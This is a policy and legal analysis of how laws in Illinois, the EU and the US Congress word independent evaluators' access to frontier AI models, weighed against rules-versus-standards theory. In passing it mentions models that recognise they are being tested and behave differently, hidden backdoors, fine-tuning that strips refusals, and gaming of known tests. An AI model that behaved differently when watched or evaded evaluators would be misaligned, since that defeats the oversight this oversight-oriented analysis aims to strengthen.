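# Should AI evaluator access be written as bright-line rules or open standards?

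## What is evaluator access, and what makes a legal duty a rule or a standard?

Evaluator access is what an outside body gets to see, run and ask about when it examines an AI company's models or practices. Developers of the most capable ("frontier") systems keep most of the relevant material private, including the model itself, the data behind it and the results of their own tests. Outsiders who want to know whether a system is dangerous therefore depend on what the developer gives them. Private contracts have mostly governed access so far, but in 2026 legislators began to make it a legal duty. A law can list what a developer must hand over, or it can require whatever is "reasonably necessary" and leave the parties, and perhaps later a court, to work out what that means.

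### Evaluators and auditors

Evaluators include nonprofits, businesses and government bodies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, works with the nonprofit METR, which evaluates frontier models, and with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI has also taken on METR, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have both examined models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed.

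Auditing an AI company involves more than testing its models. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them, and "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. An audit is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, meant to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets some standard. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company because a model can do harm without being released to the public, and because testing one component may reveal little about the overall risk.

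The audit that Illinois adopted in July 2026 is this kind of compliance audit. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the leading developers must publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and then let an independent auditor check whether they follow them. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Such an auditor needs records and conversations with staff and might make little use of the model, whereas someone who wants to know whether the model can design a pathogen mainly needs access to the model itself.

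Some evaluators have been careful about which job they claim to do. METR published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* to explain that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything. Its work has since moved closer to examining companies themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, a question that querying a model cannot answer.

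### Kinds of access

Much of the vocabulary of evaluator access comes from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts access by how far into a system the evaluator can reach.

With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs to the model and reads its outputs. To test whether a model will help someone break into a company's network, for example, the evaluator writes a few hundred requests, varies the phrasing, tries known tricks for getting around refusals, and counts the harmful answers. One harmful answer proves that the model can fail, but finding none proves little, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and ordinary test sets tend to miss backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour. The evaluator also cannot study the model apart from the filters around it. A refusal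 may come from a separate program that screens requests, and the model could be much more likely to comply once an attacker gets past that program.

Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals. A common example is the probability the model assigns to each word, or piece of a word, as it writes. Suppose the model would produce a particular working attack once in 10,000 tries. An evaluator who samples 200 answers has about a 98% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can take the text of the attack and compute how likely the model is to write it. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), the main gain over plain querying is that the evaluator can estimate a model's tendencies directly, with less noise and from fewer samples.

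White-box access gives an evaluator the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set by training), its activations (the internal signals it produces while working on an input) and its gradients (which show how a small change to an input or a weight would alter the result). The evaluator may also train the model further. Casper and colleagues illustrate the benefit with sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to the user's opinions. An evaluator who can only query the model has to collect conversations in which it did not pander, but one who has the activations can build a small classifier to guess from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier cannot tell, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander, which is stronger evidence against sycophancy than a collection of conversations without pandering.

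Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training (fine-tuning) on a small number of harmful examples can undo that training almost entirely. An evaluator who is allowed to fine-tune the model can therefore test for dangerous capabilities that the refusals hide. The developer can provide such access without handing over a copy of the model, by running the evaluator's procedures on its own servers and blocking any copying of the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access.

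Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model: source code, training data, documentation, internal test results, and help from the staff. It is separate from access to the model itself, because an evaluator can have all the weights without the training data, or the reverse. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who examined widely used training datasets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns a risk report by Anthropic, used other material of this kind, including passages missing from the report's public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

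People disagree about how much of this access an evaluator needs. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues compare black-box access to crash-testing a car and full access to inspecting every component, and they think the crash test is in many cases more than enough. They doubt that training data alone reveals much, since the same data could produce a hiring system that discriminates or one that doesn't. Their view seems right for hiring, where the question is how the system treats ordinary applicants, but it applies less well to behaviour that is rare or concealed. Unlike a car, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the reasons testing a finished model just before release is not enough.

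Researchers also draw the lines between black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide the raw text from users. On a natural reading of Casper and colleagues' definition, access to these reasoning traces is grey-box because it gives a partial view of the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues classify it as black-box, along with access to "helpful-only" versions of a model, which have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. They also count some fine-tuning as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues reserve it for white-box. A statute that guaranteed "black-box access" without defining it would therefore leave unclear whether evaluators could see reasoning traces or use helpful-only models.

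### Time and information

A list of artifacts (specific things a developer can hand over or open) can include all of the above and still leave an evaluator unable to proceed, because such lists tend to omit time and information about the model. Charnock and colleagues treat each as a separate dimension and combine them with model access into three proposed access levels.

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. The external testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had about a week. With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find the obvious problems, but they cannot design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. The start date also matters. Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before outsiders get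 a version to test.

Information about a model affects how an evaluator should interpret a result. If a model won't answer questions about pathogens, an evaluator who has the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, can check whether those instructions forbid an answer or the model doesn't know one. Casper and colleagues would class much of this information as outside-the-box access. Information is of little use to evaluators who have no time to read it, so the dimensions of access depend on each other. If a clause required only "weights", a developer could comply by delivering them without documentation on a Friday for a Monday release.

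### Rules and standards

Lawyers define "rule" and "standard" in many ways. The most workable definition here comes from the legal economist Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which distinguishes them only by when the law gets its content. The lawmaker supplies a rule's content before anyone acts, while a judge or other official supplies a standard's content afterwards, case by case.

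A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule. The legislature sets the permitted speed in advance, so a court only has to determine how fast the driver was going. "Drive reasonably" is a standard. Driving at 60 may well be reasonable on a dry, empty road, while even 40 may be too fast in thick fog, and the driver finds out for certain only if a court has to decide.

The same contrast is possible in one sentence about access:

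- "At least 30 days before release, the developer must give the evaluator query access to the model, its raw reasoning traces and its incident logs."
- "The developer must give the evaluator all materials reasonably necessary for the evaluation."

Both sentences are invented examples, though the open one is close to the Illinois audit clause as described in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. A developer can tell from the list what to prepare, but under "reasonably necessary", both the developer and the evaluator have to predict what somebody else will later think necessary.

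Rules and standards differ by degree. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, contrasts a law that lists the hazardous substances nobody may release into the water supply with a law that forbids releasing "hazardous substances" and leaves adjudicators to decide which substances count. Adding a partial list to the second law would move it towards a rule. The Illinois clause does this to a small extent by specifying that the auditor's access includes unredacted versions of the documents a developer must publish. Kaplow adds that if everyone knows the adjudicator will rely on a particular government study of hazardous substances, the open law already works almost like a rule, without any change to its text. A law is like a rule to the extent that the parties can know in advance what it requires, and its text is only one source of that knowledge.

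Whether a law is a rule or a standard doesn't determine how detailed it is. "The evaluator gets 20 business days" is a very simple rule. A schedule that set different artifacts and deadlines for each type of model and each type of risk would also be a rule, and might run to forty pages. Standards vary in the same way. An official applying "appropriate access" could weigh the severity of the risk, the security of the evaluator's premises, the cost to the developer and the state of testing methods, or could just ask what other companies do. Kaplow disputes the common assumption that standards are subtler because they leave every factor open to consideration. He argues that adjudicators have limited time and money and look at far fewer factors than they could, while tax codes, which consist of rules, draw finer distinctions than a jury would if simply asked what a taxpayer ought to pay.

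Even a careful rule leaves some doubt. A rule against taking vehicles into a public park plainly covers cars, but Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and aeroplanes. He argued that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases", which a person has to decide because logic cannot settle them. Hart calls this feature the open texture of law and discusses it in the opening part of *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter in *The Concept of Law*.

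The American jurist Lon Fuller thought Hart had conceded too little. As Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller maintained that a rule's language can never determine an outcome by itself. Fuller's counterexample was a Second World War truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but the rule was hardly meant to exclude it.

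Even Hart's milder claim creates a problem for lists of artifacts. "Model weights" has a firm core, but "reasoning traces" is less settled. A developer might offer a summary that a second model wrote from the raw text, and the evaluator might say that this is not a trace at all. Open texture differs from a standard because the drafter of a standard leaves its content open on purpose, while open texture is the doubt that remains after a drafter has tried to remove it. Standards rely on words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" because these words have a large penumbra and a small core.

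### A case to test the wording

Suppose the law gives an evaluator 30 days to test an unreleased model. The evaluator asks for the raw reasoning traces and a version of the model without safety training. The developer offers the query access a paying customer would have.

Both sides have reasonable arguments. The traces can help the evaluator distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is refusing or holding back, and the version without safety training gives a better idea of the most harm the model could do if someone broke its safeguards. The developer can reply that this version would help a malicious tester carry out a cyberattack, that leaked findings about the model's safeguards would help attackers, and that controlled access takes up the time of staff who are busy with the release. It can also argue that query access is enough to test the product the public will use.

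Under the listing clause above, the evaluator gets the traces, though there may be a dispute about summaries, but not the version without safety training, because the list omits it. Under the "reasonably necessary" clause, it may be entitled to both or neither, depending on what the evaluation is for and who decides what it needs. Thirty days contain about 21 or 22 working days, so a week of argument would leave the evaluator with fewer than the 20 working days that the EU's code treats as appropriate.

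## How do current laws and bills word the duty to give access?

Illinois, the European Commission and two members of the US Congress all wrote access clauses in 2026, and all the clauses are close to open standards. None requires a developer to open a fixed set of artifacts such as weights, reasoning traces and incident logs. They still differ a good deal, because how much access is "reasonably necessary" depends on its purpose. An auditor checking whether a company followed its own written procedures can work mostly from documents, but someone judging whether the company's safeguards would withstand an attacker probably can't. The clauses also differ in whether anyone has to specify in writing what the developer must open before it has to give access.

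### Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor each year and give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary to comply with the third party's obligations". A developer of frontier models qualifies only if its annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, is above $500 million. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

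The clause guarantees the auditor only the unredacted versions of documents the developer publishes under the Act, which are its safety framework and the transparency report it issues with each new model. The developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must keep the full text for five years. Redacted passages can be useful, and METR drew on some when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. But the guarantee doesn't cover records the company made for its own use, such as test logs, incident files or the minutes of a decision to release a model. The auditor has to rely on the words "reasonably necessary" to get those.

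What the phrase covers depends on the auditor's job. The framework must describe how the developer handles ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the protection of unreleased weights and the risks of using its own models internally. The developer must then follow the framework. The auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied, explains any material deviation and the reasons for it, and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail. An auditor would struggle to explain why a developer departed from its framework without seeing the messages or minutes that record the decision, so on any sensible reading the auditor is entitled to a fairly wide range of internal records.

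Access to the model is more doubtful. Suppose a framework commits the company to testing every new model for help with biological weapons. The auditor could read only the test records, or could also rerun a sample of the tests to check that the records are accurate. Financial auditors often rerun a client's controls in the same way, a procedure they call reperformance. Illinois requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", so the scope of access depends on a second open standard. Access to the model becomes reasonably necessary if AI auditors come to treat rerunning tests as normal practice, but not if they settle for reading the records.

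An auditor might also argue that it needs access to the model to check the developer's statements. The part of the Act under audit also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and company documents can't fully establish whether a statement about a model is true. The developer would reply that the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so the auditor only needs to know what the developer knew when it made the statement. The developer's argument seems stronger, at least until something in the documents looks wrong.

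The word "materials" is also a problem. The Illinois clause does not mention staff or computer systems, although an auditor can hardly assess how a company empowers its senior safety personnel without talking to them. The drafters seem to have had documents in mind, because the "security protocols" that a developer may impose include limits on note-taking and on copying, keeping or removing materials, as well as review at the developer's own premises and confidentiality requirements.

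The developer also does not have to show that a restriction is reasonable or no wider than it needs to be. A ban on taking notes is a nuisance for an auditor reading a 40-page framework, but it could defeat the purpose of reviewing a year of incident logs. The clause lets the developer set conditions on how the auditor reads the materials but not withhold them, though strict enough conditions have nearly the same effect as withholding. Refusing access is also not on the list of failures for which Illinois can fine a company.

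In Illinois, the auditor sees more than the state does. The developer sends the state's emergency management agency and attorney general a redacted copy of the audit report, and any copy they request is also redacted. The report must describe the audit's method and the nature of the information reviewed, but the auditor is not expressly required to state what the developer refused to show. Officials may therefore have to infer a refusal from what the report leaves out.

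Evaluators who are not compliance auditors get no right of access. Developers must describe their approach to using third parties in risk assessment and publish a summary of how far outside evaluators took part in assessing each new model. California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires the same disclosure but no audit. Under either law, a developer that gave no outside evaluators access could apparently comply by reporting that none were involved.

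There seems to have been little bargaining over the wording late in the process. The audit provisions and the access clause in the enacted Illinois law are identical to those in the engrossed version, the text as it left the first chamber.

### European Union

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models, either itself or through independent experts. It can request access through an API (the interface other programs use to query a model) or "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted on 20 July and is now in force, sets out the details.

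Under Article 2 of the regulation, the access requested must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". A list of examples follows:

- access through an API
- "internal access", which the article does not define
- source code
- model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while interacting with it

The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and for more than that.

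All of these examples come after the word "may", so no developer has to hand over weights merely because the regulation mentions them. But because the list includes weights and hosting servers, a developer can no longer argue that "further appropriate technical means" in the AI Act covers only a better API. It can still argue that weights or servers are not appropriate to a particular evaluation.

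The reference to employees keeps the regulation current as developers build new tools. A list written in 2026 can't name a debugging tool that a developer will build in 2028, but if the developer's own researchers use the tool, the Commission can ask for the same access without an amendment. The reference probably also covers raw reasoning traces, which the examples omit, provided that staff can see them. The examples also omit training data and incident records, but the Commission can request documents and information separately under Article 91 of the AI Act.

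The EU text differs most from the American ones in its procedure. When the Commission requests access, its decision must specify the technical means, tools and components involved, the conditions, and a time limit. The decision may also set minimum levels of performance, latency and throughput. These minimums can determine whether a test is possible. Suppose an evaluator wants to send a model 100,000 prompts and the developer's interface accepts one every ten seconds. Sending them all would take more than eleven days, or about 40% of the 20 business days (four weeks) in the EU's code of practice.

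The European Commission gives legal certainty and proportionality as its reasons for having to specify these details. Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. The clause starts as a standard, because it leaves the Commission to decide exactly what a developer must open. The decision then gives the developer a list and a deadline before it has to do anything, so for the developer the duty works mostly like a rule. Illinois has no equivalent step. The auditor asks for something, the developer agrees or refuses, and the meaning of "reasonably necessary" stays unsettled unless the dispute goes further.

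Even after a decision, the duty is still partly open-ended, because the developer must make sure that no technical or other constraint would "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". A company that opened the specified interface but left the model behind a filter that blocked the evaluator's questions about pathogens would probably still be in breach, even though it had given the listed access.

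The EU regulation reverses the American arrangement on security by giving developers no power to set protocols for the people examining them. The experts must commit to confidentiality and to maintaining suitable security, and the Commission must consider experts' security arrangements before appointing them. It can also require a developer to stop logging the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. A developer that could read the evaluator's queries would learn what the tests were, and could train its next model to pass them.

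Only the Commission and the experts it appoints can use the clause. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo Research both work with developers, which would count against them but not automatically rule them out. A developer can submit reasoned objections to a particular expert. The clause also applies only when the Commission decides to evaluate a model, whereas Illinois audits happen every year. The European text gives the examiner more power, but it could apply to very few models.

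### United States Congress

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) reported. Seven weeks later Obernolte turned its part on frontier models into a stand-alone bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill has two access clauses, which serve different purposes.

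Section 4(c) of the bill covers compliance auditors and applies to developers that have taken in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Much of its wording matches the Illinois clause. Unredacted versions of published documents are again the only artifact named, and a developer may impose the same restrictions. But access must be "timely", and it extends to "materials, records, personnel, systems, and all other information" that the auditor reasonably needs. These broad categories do not specify which records a developer should prepare. They do establish that an auditor may interview staff, which the Illinois text leaves in doubt, and they make it much harder to argue that the clause does not cover a running model at all.

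Read very literally, "reasonably necessary" might qualify only the last item, "all other information", which would entitle the auditor to every record and system in the company. A court would probably reject this reading, since "other" implies that the items before it are also information of the kind the auditor needs. Drafters could easily remove the doubt by putting the qualifier first.

The more serious weakness is that the federal auditor checks compliance with the developer's own framework, so what the audit requires depends on what the developer wrote. If a framework promises red-teaming by outside experts, the auditor clearly needs records of it, but if it promises only to "consider" such testing, there may be little for the auditor to examine. The FRONTIER Act limits this problem by directing the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment,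 though how much that helps would depend on how demanding the requirements were.

Section 5(e) would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. They would have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by a new under secretary at the Commerce Department, to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The bill defines safeguards as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would have to consider risks from internal use as well as from public release.

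The scope words are almost the same as in section 4(c), but they cover more because the task is harder. A verifier can't easily weigh a model's risks against its benefits without testing the model, or at least examining closely how someone else tested it. A verifier may also subcontract part of the work to a specialist organisation, which would "stand in the place of" the verifier. This seems to let a technical evaluator without its own licence get access, although the bill applies the phrase to the verifier's obligations and does not expressly mention its rights.

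Developers have less control over conditions here. Their protocols must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information". Cybersecurity, public safety and national security are grounds for restrictions in section 4(c) but are not listed here. A company that wanted to keep its weights on its own servers would have to defend this as protection of a trade secret, which shouldn't be difficult. The verifier's report, which goes to the government, must describe any material limitation on scope, access or information, so it would include a refusal. Refusing access would also expose the company to daily fines.

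The licensing process might do more to settle the meaning of "reasonably necessary" than the clause itself. To get a licence, an organisation must submit a plan setting out the benchmarks, metrics and methods it would use, and the under secretary must find every element adequate. The under secretary must also set minimum requirements for assessments. If an approved plan included fine-tuning a model to test for capabilities hidden by its refusals, the developer would know long before the assessment that the verifier needed fine-tuning access. The open duty would then work almost like a rule, as in Kaplow's hazardous-substances example. This depends on regulations that do not exist yet, and the under secretary could still approve a vague plan.

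The June draft of the Great American AI Act allowed developers to impose "access limitations" alongside security protocols and confidentiality requirements, as long as all of them were narrowly tailored. The July bill dropped the phrase "access limitations". A protocol governs how a verifier sees something, while an access limitation can prevent the verifier from seeing it. Without the phrase, a developer that wants to withhold an artifact has to argue that the verifier doesn't reasonably need it. The July bill kept the duty to report limitations on access, so the drafters presumably still expected some.

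The other change works in the opposite direction for many companies. In the draft, one licensed verifier checked both compliance and adequacy at every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The bill splits the two jobs and reserves the licensed verifier for the very largest. Take a developer with revenue of $1 billion a year that has spent $8 billion on AI over three years. Under the draft it would have faced a licensed verifier, a requirement of narrow tailoring and a duty to report limitations. Under the bill it gets only the compliance auditor, with broader grounds for restrictions and no express duty to report what the auditor couldn't see. (The draft's "access limitations" would have helped this developer, so the comparison isn't entirely one-sided.)

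The bill also requires compliance audits to follow "generally accepted auditing approaches", replacing the word "standards" in Illinois's "generally accepted auditing standards". The Illinois phrase is an established term in American financial auditing, so a lawyer could use it to argue that the audit must follow that profession's methods, including reperformance. The bill's phrase is not an established term, so it leaves the auditor's method, and therefore the auditor's access, a little less settled.

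The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still pressing for a markup, the session where a committee amends and votes on a bill (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

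If Congress passed the bill or a similar one, the federal access clause could replace the Illinois clause for developers that chose to follow the federal law, even without a ban on state laws. Illinois's emergency management agency must designate federal laws that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own, including on independent audits. A developer can then comply with the Illinois Act by declaring that it will follow the designated federal law.

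### The same request under each clause

The evaluator in the earlier example had 30 days before release and wanted raw reasoning traces and a version of the model without safety training.

In Illinois this evaluator has no claim to access unless it is also the company's compliance auditor. Even then, what it can see depends largely on the company's framework. If the company has promised to monitor its models' reasoning for signs of deception, the traces are evidence of whether it did, and the auditor should get at least a sample. If the company has promised nothing about traces, the auditor would need some other reason to see them. The version without safety training would be reasonably necessary only in unusual cases, such as when the framework commits the company to testing that version and the auditor has grounds to doubt the results. The 30 days before release have no special status,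 because the audit is annual and could happen months after the model's release.

A licensed verifier under section 5(e) of the FRONTIER Act would have a much better case for access to a version of the model without safeguards. Its job is to say whether the safeguards are adequate, and one way to measure their effect is to compare the model with and without them. The developer could offer the results of its own tests on the unprotected version instead, and the phrase "reasonably necessary" leaves open whether those results are enough. It's also unclear what happens if no unprotected version exists, since a duty to give access to systems does not obviously include a duty to build one.

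In the EU, the Commission could write both items into its decision and set a date. If the developer's researchers already use an unprotected version, the Commission can point to the examples in the regulation, which include employee-level access. If no such version exists, the Commission can ask for the weights or fine-tuning access, and its expert could then remove most of the safety training. The developer could still object that this access is not appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation, but it would have to contest a specific written demand, which is harder than declining a request from an auditor it hired.

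### The clauses compared

Of these clauses, only the EU's is in force as of December 2026. The Illinois clause is the closest to a pure standard. When the developer has to act, the EU clause is the closest to a list.

| Clause | Scope words | Named items | Conditions the developer may set | Who may use it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois General Assembly, section 10(d)(1) | "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit | Unredacted versions of published documents | Security protocols, with no requirement that they be reasonable or narrow | Compliance auditor hired by the developer each year | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 1 January 2028 |
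| European Commission, Article 2 | "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" | Examples only (weights, source code, hosting infrastructure, employee-level access); each decision must specify what to open | None; experts accept confidentiality and security duties | The Commission and the experts it appoints | In force |
| FRONTIER Act, section 4(c)(1) | Materials, records, personnel, systems and other information "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Unredacted versions of published documents | Much the same as in Illinois | Compliance auditor hired by the developer each year | Bill, not enacted |
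| FRONTIER Act, section 5(e) | The same categories, unredacted and on request, as "reasonably necessary" for assessment and monitoring | None beyond the categories | Reasonable protocols, narrowly tailored to protect business secrets; the verifier reports any material limitation | Licensed verifier, at the largest developers only | Bill, not enacted |
| Great American AI Act draft, section 112(d) | As in section 5(e) of the bill | None beyond the categories | As in section 5(e), plus "access limitations" | Licensed verifier, at developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Discussion draft; its frontier provisions became the basis of the July bill |

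## When does legal theory favour a rule, and when a standard?

The 2026 clauses are mostly open standards. According to the economic theory of legal drafting, this is sensible if disputes over access are rare or vary widely, but wasteful if the same disputes recur. The theory also assumes that someone impartial eventually decides what the open terms mean, which is doubtful for evaluator access.

### How often people use the law

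Kaplow compares the costs of rules and standards at three points: when lawmakers write the law, when the people subject to it work out what it requires, and when an adjudicator applies it in a dispute. A rule takes more work to write because the lawmaker must settle its content in advance. To list the artifacts an AI developer must open, officials would have to find out which records developers keep, which ones evaluators use and how risky it is to share each of them. A drafter who writes "reasonably necessary" can skip this research, but the developer and the auditor then have to do part of it at every audit, and an adjudicator may have to repeat it.

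A rule costs the lawmaker more to write than a standard, but only once, while the savings recur each time people use the law. The choice therefore depends largely on how often they use it. In Kaplow's example, many small businesses dispose of dry-cleaning and automotive fluids, and few could work out the environmental effects on their own, so it makes sense for a regulator to study the question once and announce which methods are allowed. For a substance that hardly anyone uses, the regulator might pay for the study and find that the situation never comes up.

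A simple version of the argument fits in one equation. Let R and S be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and let r and s be the costs of each application, including those of the developer, the auditor and any adjudicator. After n audits, the rule has cost R + rn in total and the standard S + sn. The two are equal at

n* = (R − S) / (s − r)

Suppose, for illustration, that a good list of artifacts costs $2 million to write and an open clause costs $200,000. Suppose also that legal and preparatory work for each audit costs $30,000 under the list and $150,000 under the open clause. The list costs $1.8 million more at the start but saves $120,000 per audit, so it breaks even after 15 audits. Five developers would reach that total in three years with one audit each per year, or in 18 months with two.

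Whether a rule is justified depends on how often firms use the law, so five firms may be enough. Kaplow warns against judging this frequency from the number of reported cases, because a rule can guide many people who never have a dispute. A single audit may also involve dozens of requests for records. And if several states adopted the same list, they would share the cost of writing it. However, the result depends heavily on s, which is hard to estimate before the first Illinois audits in 2028. If the open clause cost only $60,000 per audit, the list would need 60 audits to break even, which would take twelve years with five developers.

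Legal costs are only part of the comparison. People who can cheaply find out what the law requires are more likely to do it, so Kaplow also expects rules to produce better compliance. If that improvement is worth b per audit, the equation becomes

n* = (R − S) / (s − r + b)

With b at $60,000, the list breaks even after 10 audits. In frontier AI, b could be far larger than any legal fee, because an auditor who sees the incident logs might notice a problem that would otherwise cause serious harm. But b can also be negative, because a list that omits something the auditor would have obtained under the open clause makes the audit worse.

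### When the list goes out of date

Suppose developers' tools and methods change so fast that the list is useless after 18 months. With five developers each audited once a year, the list would be used 7.5 times on average, about half the number of uses needed to break even. By then it would have cost about $2.2 million in total, compared with about $1.3 million for the open clause. With two audits a year each, the list would break even just as it expired. On these numbers, a list that officials have to write from scratch every 18 months can at best do as well as the open clause, unless it also improves compliance.

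Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, counts fast change as a reason to prefer standards. A safety device that is too expensive to justify this year may be worth installing next year. A rule that excuses manufacturers who leave it out would then need amending, but a standard that requires every cost-justified precaution would not.

Kaplow finds this argument less persuasive. Lawmakers can revise rules, and they often do in areas that rely heavily on them, such as tax and environmental law. A standard's meaning can change without an amendment, but then the people subject to it have to guess when it has changed.

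Updating a list should also cost less than writing the first one, since model weights and incident logs would probably still belong on it 18 months later. With five audits a year, an up-to-date list saves $900,000 over 18 months, so an update is worth making if it costs less than that. If each update costs $500,000, the list takes five and a half years to recover its initial cost instead of three.

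The cost of an update depends mostly on who makes it. An agency that could amend a schedule after a short consultation might well stay under the limit. Congress is a poor choice, given how slowly its AI bills have moved. Delay matters even if amendments are cheap. If each amendment takes two years and the list is out of date after 18 months, auditors will spend much of their time working from an old list.

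### Whether the words fit the purpose

The break-even equation treats the list and the open clause as two ways of saying the same thing, but they rarely cover the same cases. Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, names three qualities of a good legal text. It is transparent if its words have clear meanings that everyone concerned accepts. It is accessible if people can apply it to an actual situation without much effort, and congruent if it produces the behaviour the lawmaker wanted. Diver illustrates them with three ways to write a law on when airline pilots must stop flying:

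- Nobody may fly a commercial aircraft after turning 60.
- Nobody may fly one if they pose an unreasonable risk of an accident.
- Nobody may fly one if they fall into a disqualifying category in a set of tables, which combine age, experience, hours in the air, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements.

The age limit is clear and easy to apply, but it grounds many pilots who could safely continue and may let some dangerous younger ones keep flying. The "unreasonable risk" standard is closer to what the lawmaker wants, but two examiners could easily disagree about the same pilot. The tables are objective and may well sort pilots accurately, but they are laborious to use.

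Compromises have similar problems. An exemption for "reasonably healthy" pilots over 60 brings the vagueness back. Diver's other suggestion, an exemption for those who can press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes, is perfectly clear but has little to do with flying.

An access clause that names weights, raw reasoning traces and incident logs is like the age limit, and one that grants access where "reasonably necessary" is like the "unreasonable risk" test. A long schedule matching artifacts to types of model and risk would be like the tables.

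Like Kaplow, Diver warns that wording alone doesn't show how clear a law is in practice. To measure transparency, a lawmaker could give hypothetical cases to a sample of the people who will use the law and see how often their answers agree. The share of answers that match what the lawmaker intended would measure congruence, and the time people take to answer would measure accessibility. Diver considers such tests an expensive substitute for seeing the law in use, but testing a law on evaluator access should be fairly cheap because so few people would use it. Legislators could ask some AI companies' lawyers and some evaluators which of twenty imaginary access requests are "reasonably necessary". If the two groups disagreed on half of them, the phrase would not be transparent enough to rely on.

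Adding a list of factors to a standard does little to make it more definite. A drafter might require "appropriate access" and list the severity of the risk and the cost to the developer as factors. Diver objects that such lists leave open what each factor means and how much weight it carries. A developer could still refuse nearly any request by stressing the cost. Naming the artifacts a developer must provide is more useful, because the developer then has to provide them regardless of other considerations.

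Rules have their own typical errors. A rule is over-inclusive if it covers cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive if it misses cases within it. Korobkin imagines a ban on noise above 100 decibels in residential areas at night. Someone could legally play a stereo at 99 decibels next to a sleeping neighbour's window, and the limit may even encourage people to go right up to it. A list of artifacts that evaluators must receive could be over-inclusive by requiring model weights for an audit that only checks whether staff followed procedures. It could be under-inclusive by leaving out transcripts of the AI agents a developer uses internally.

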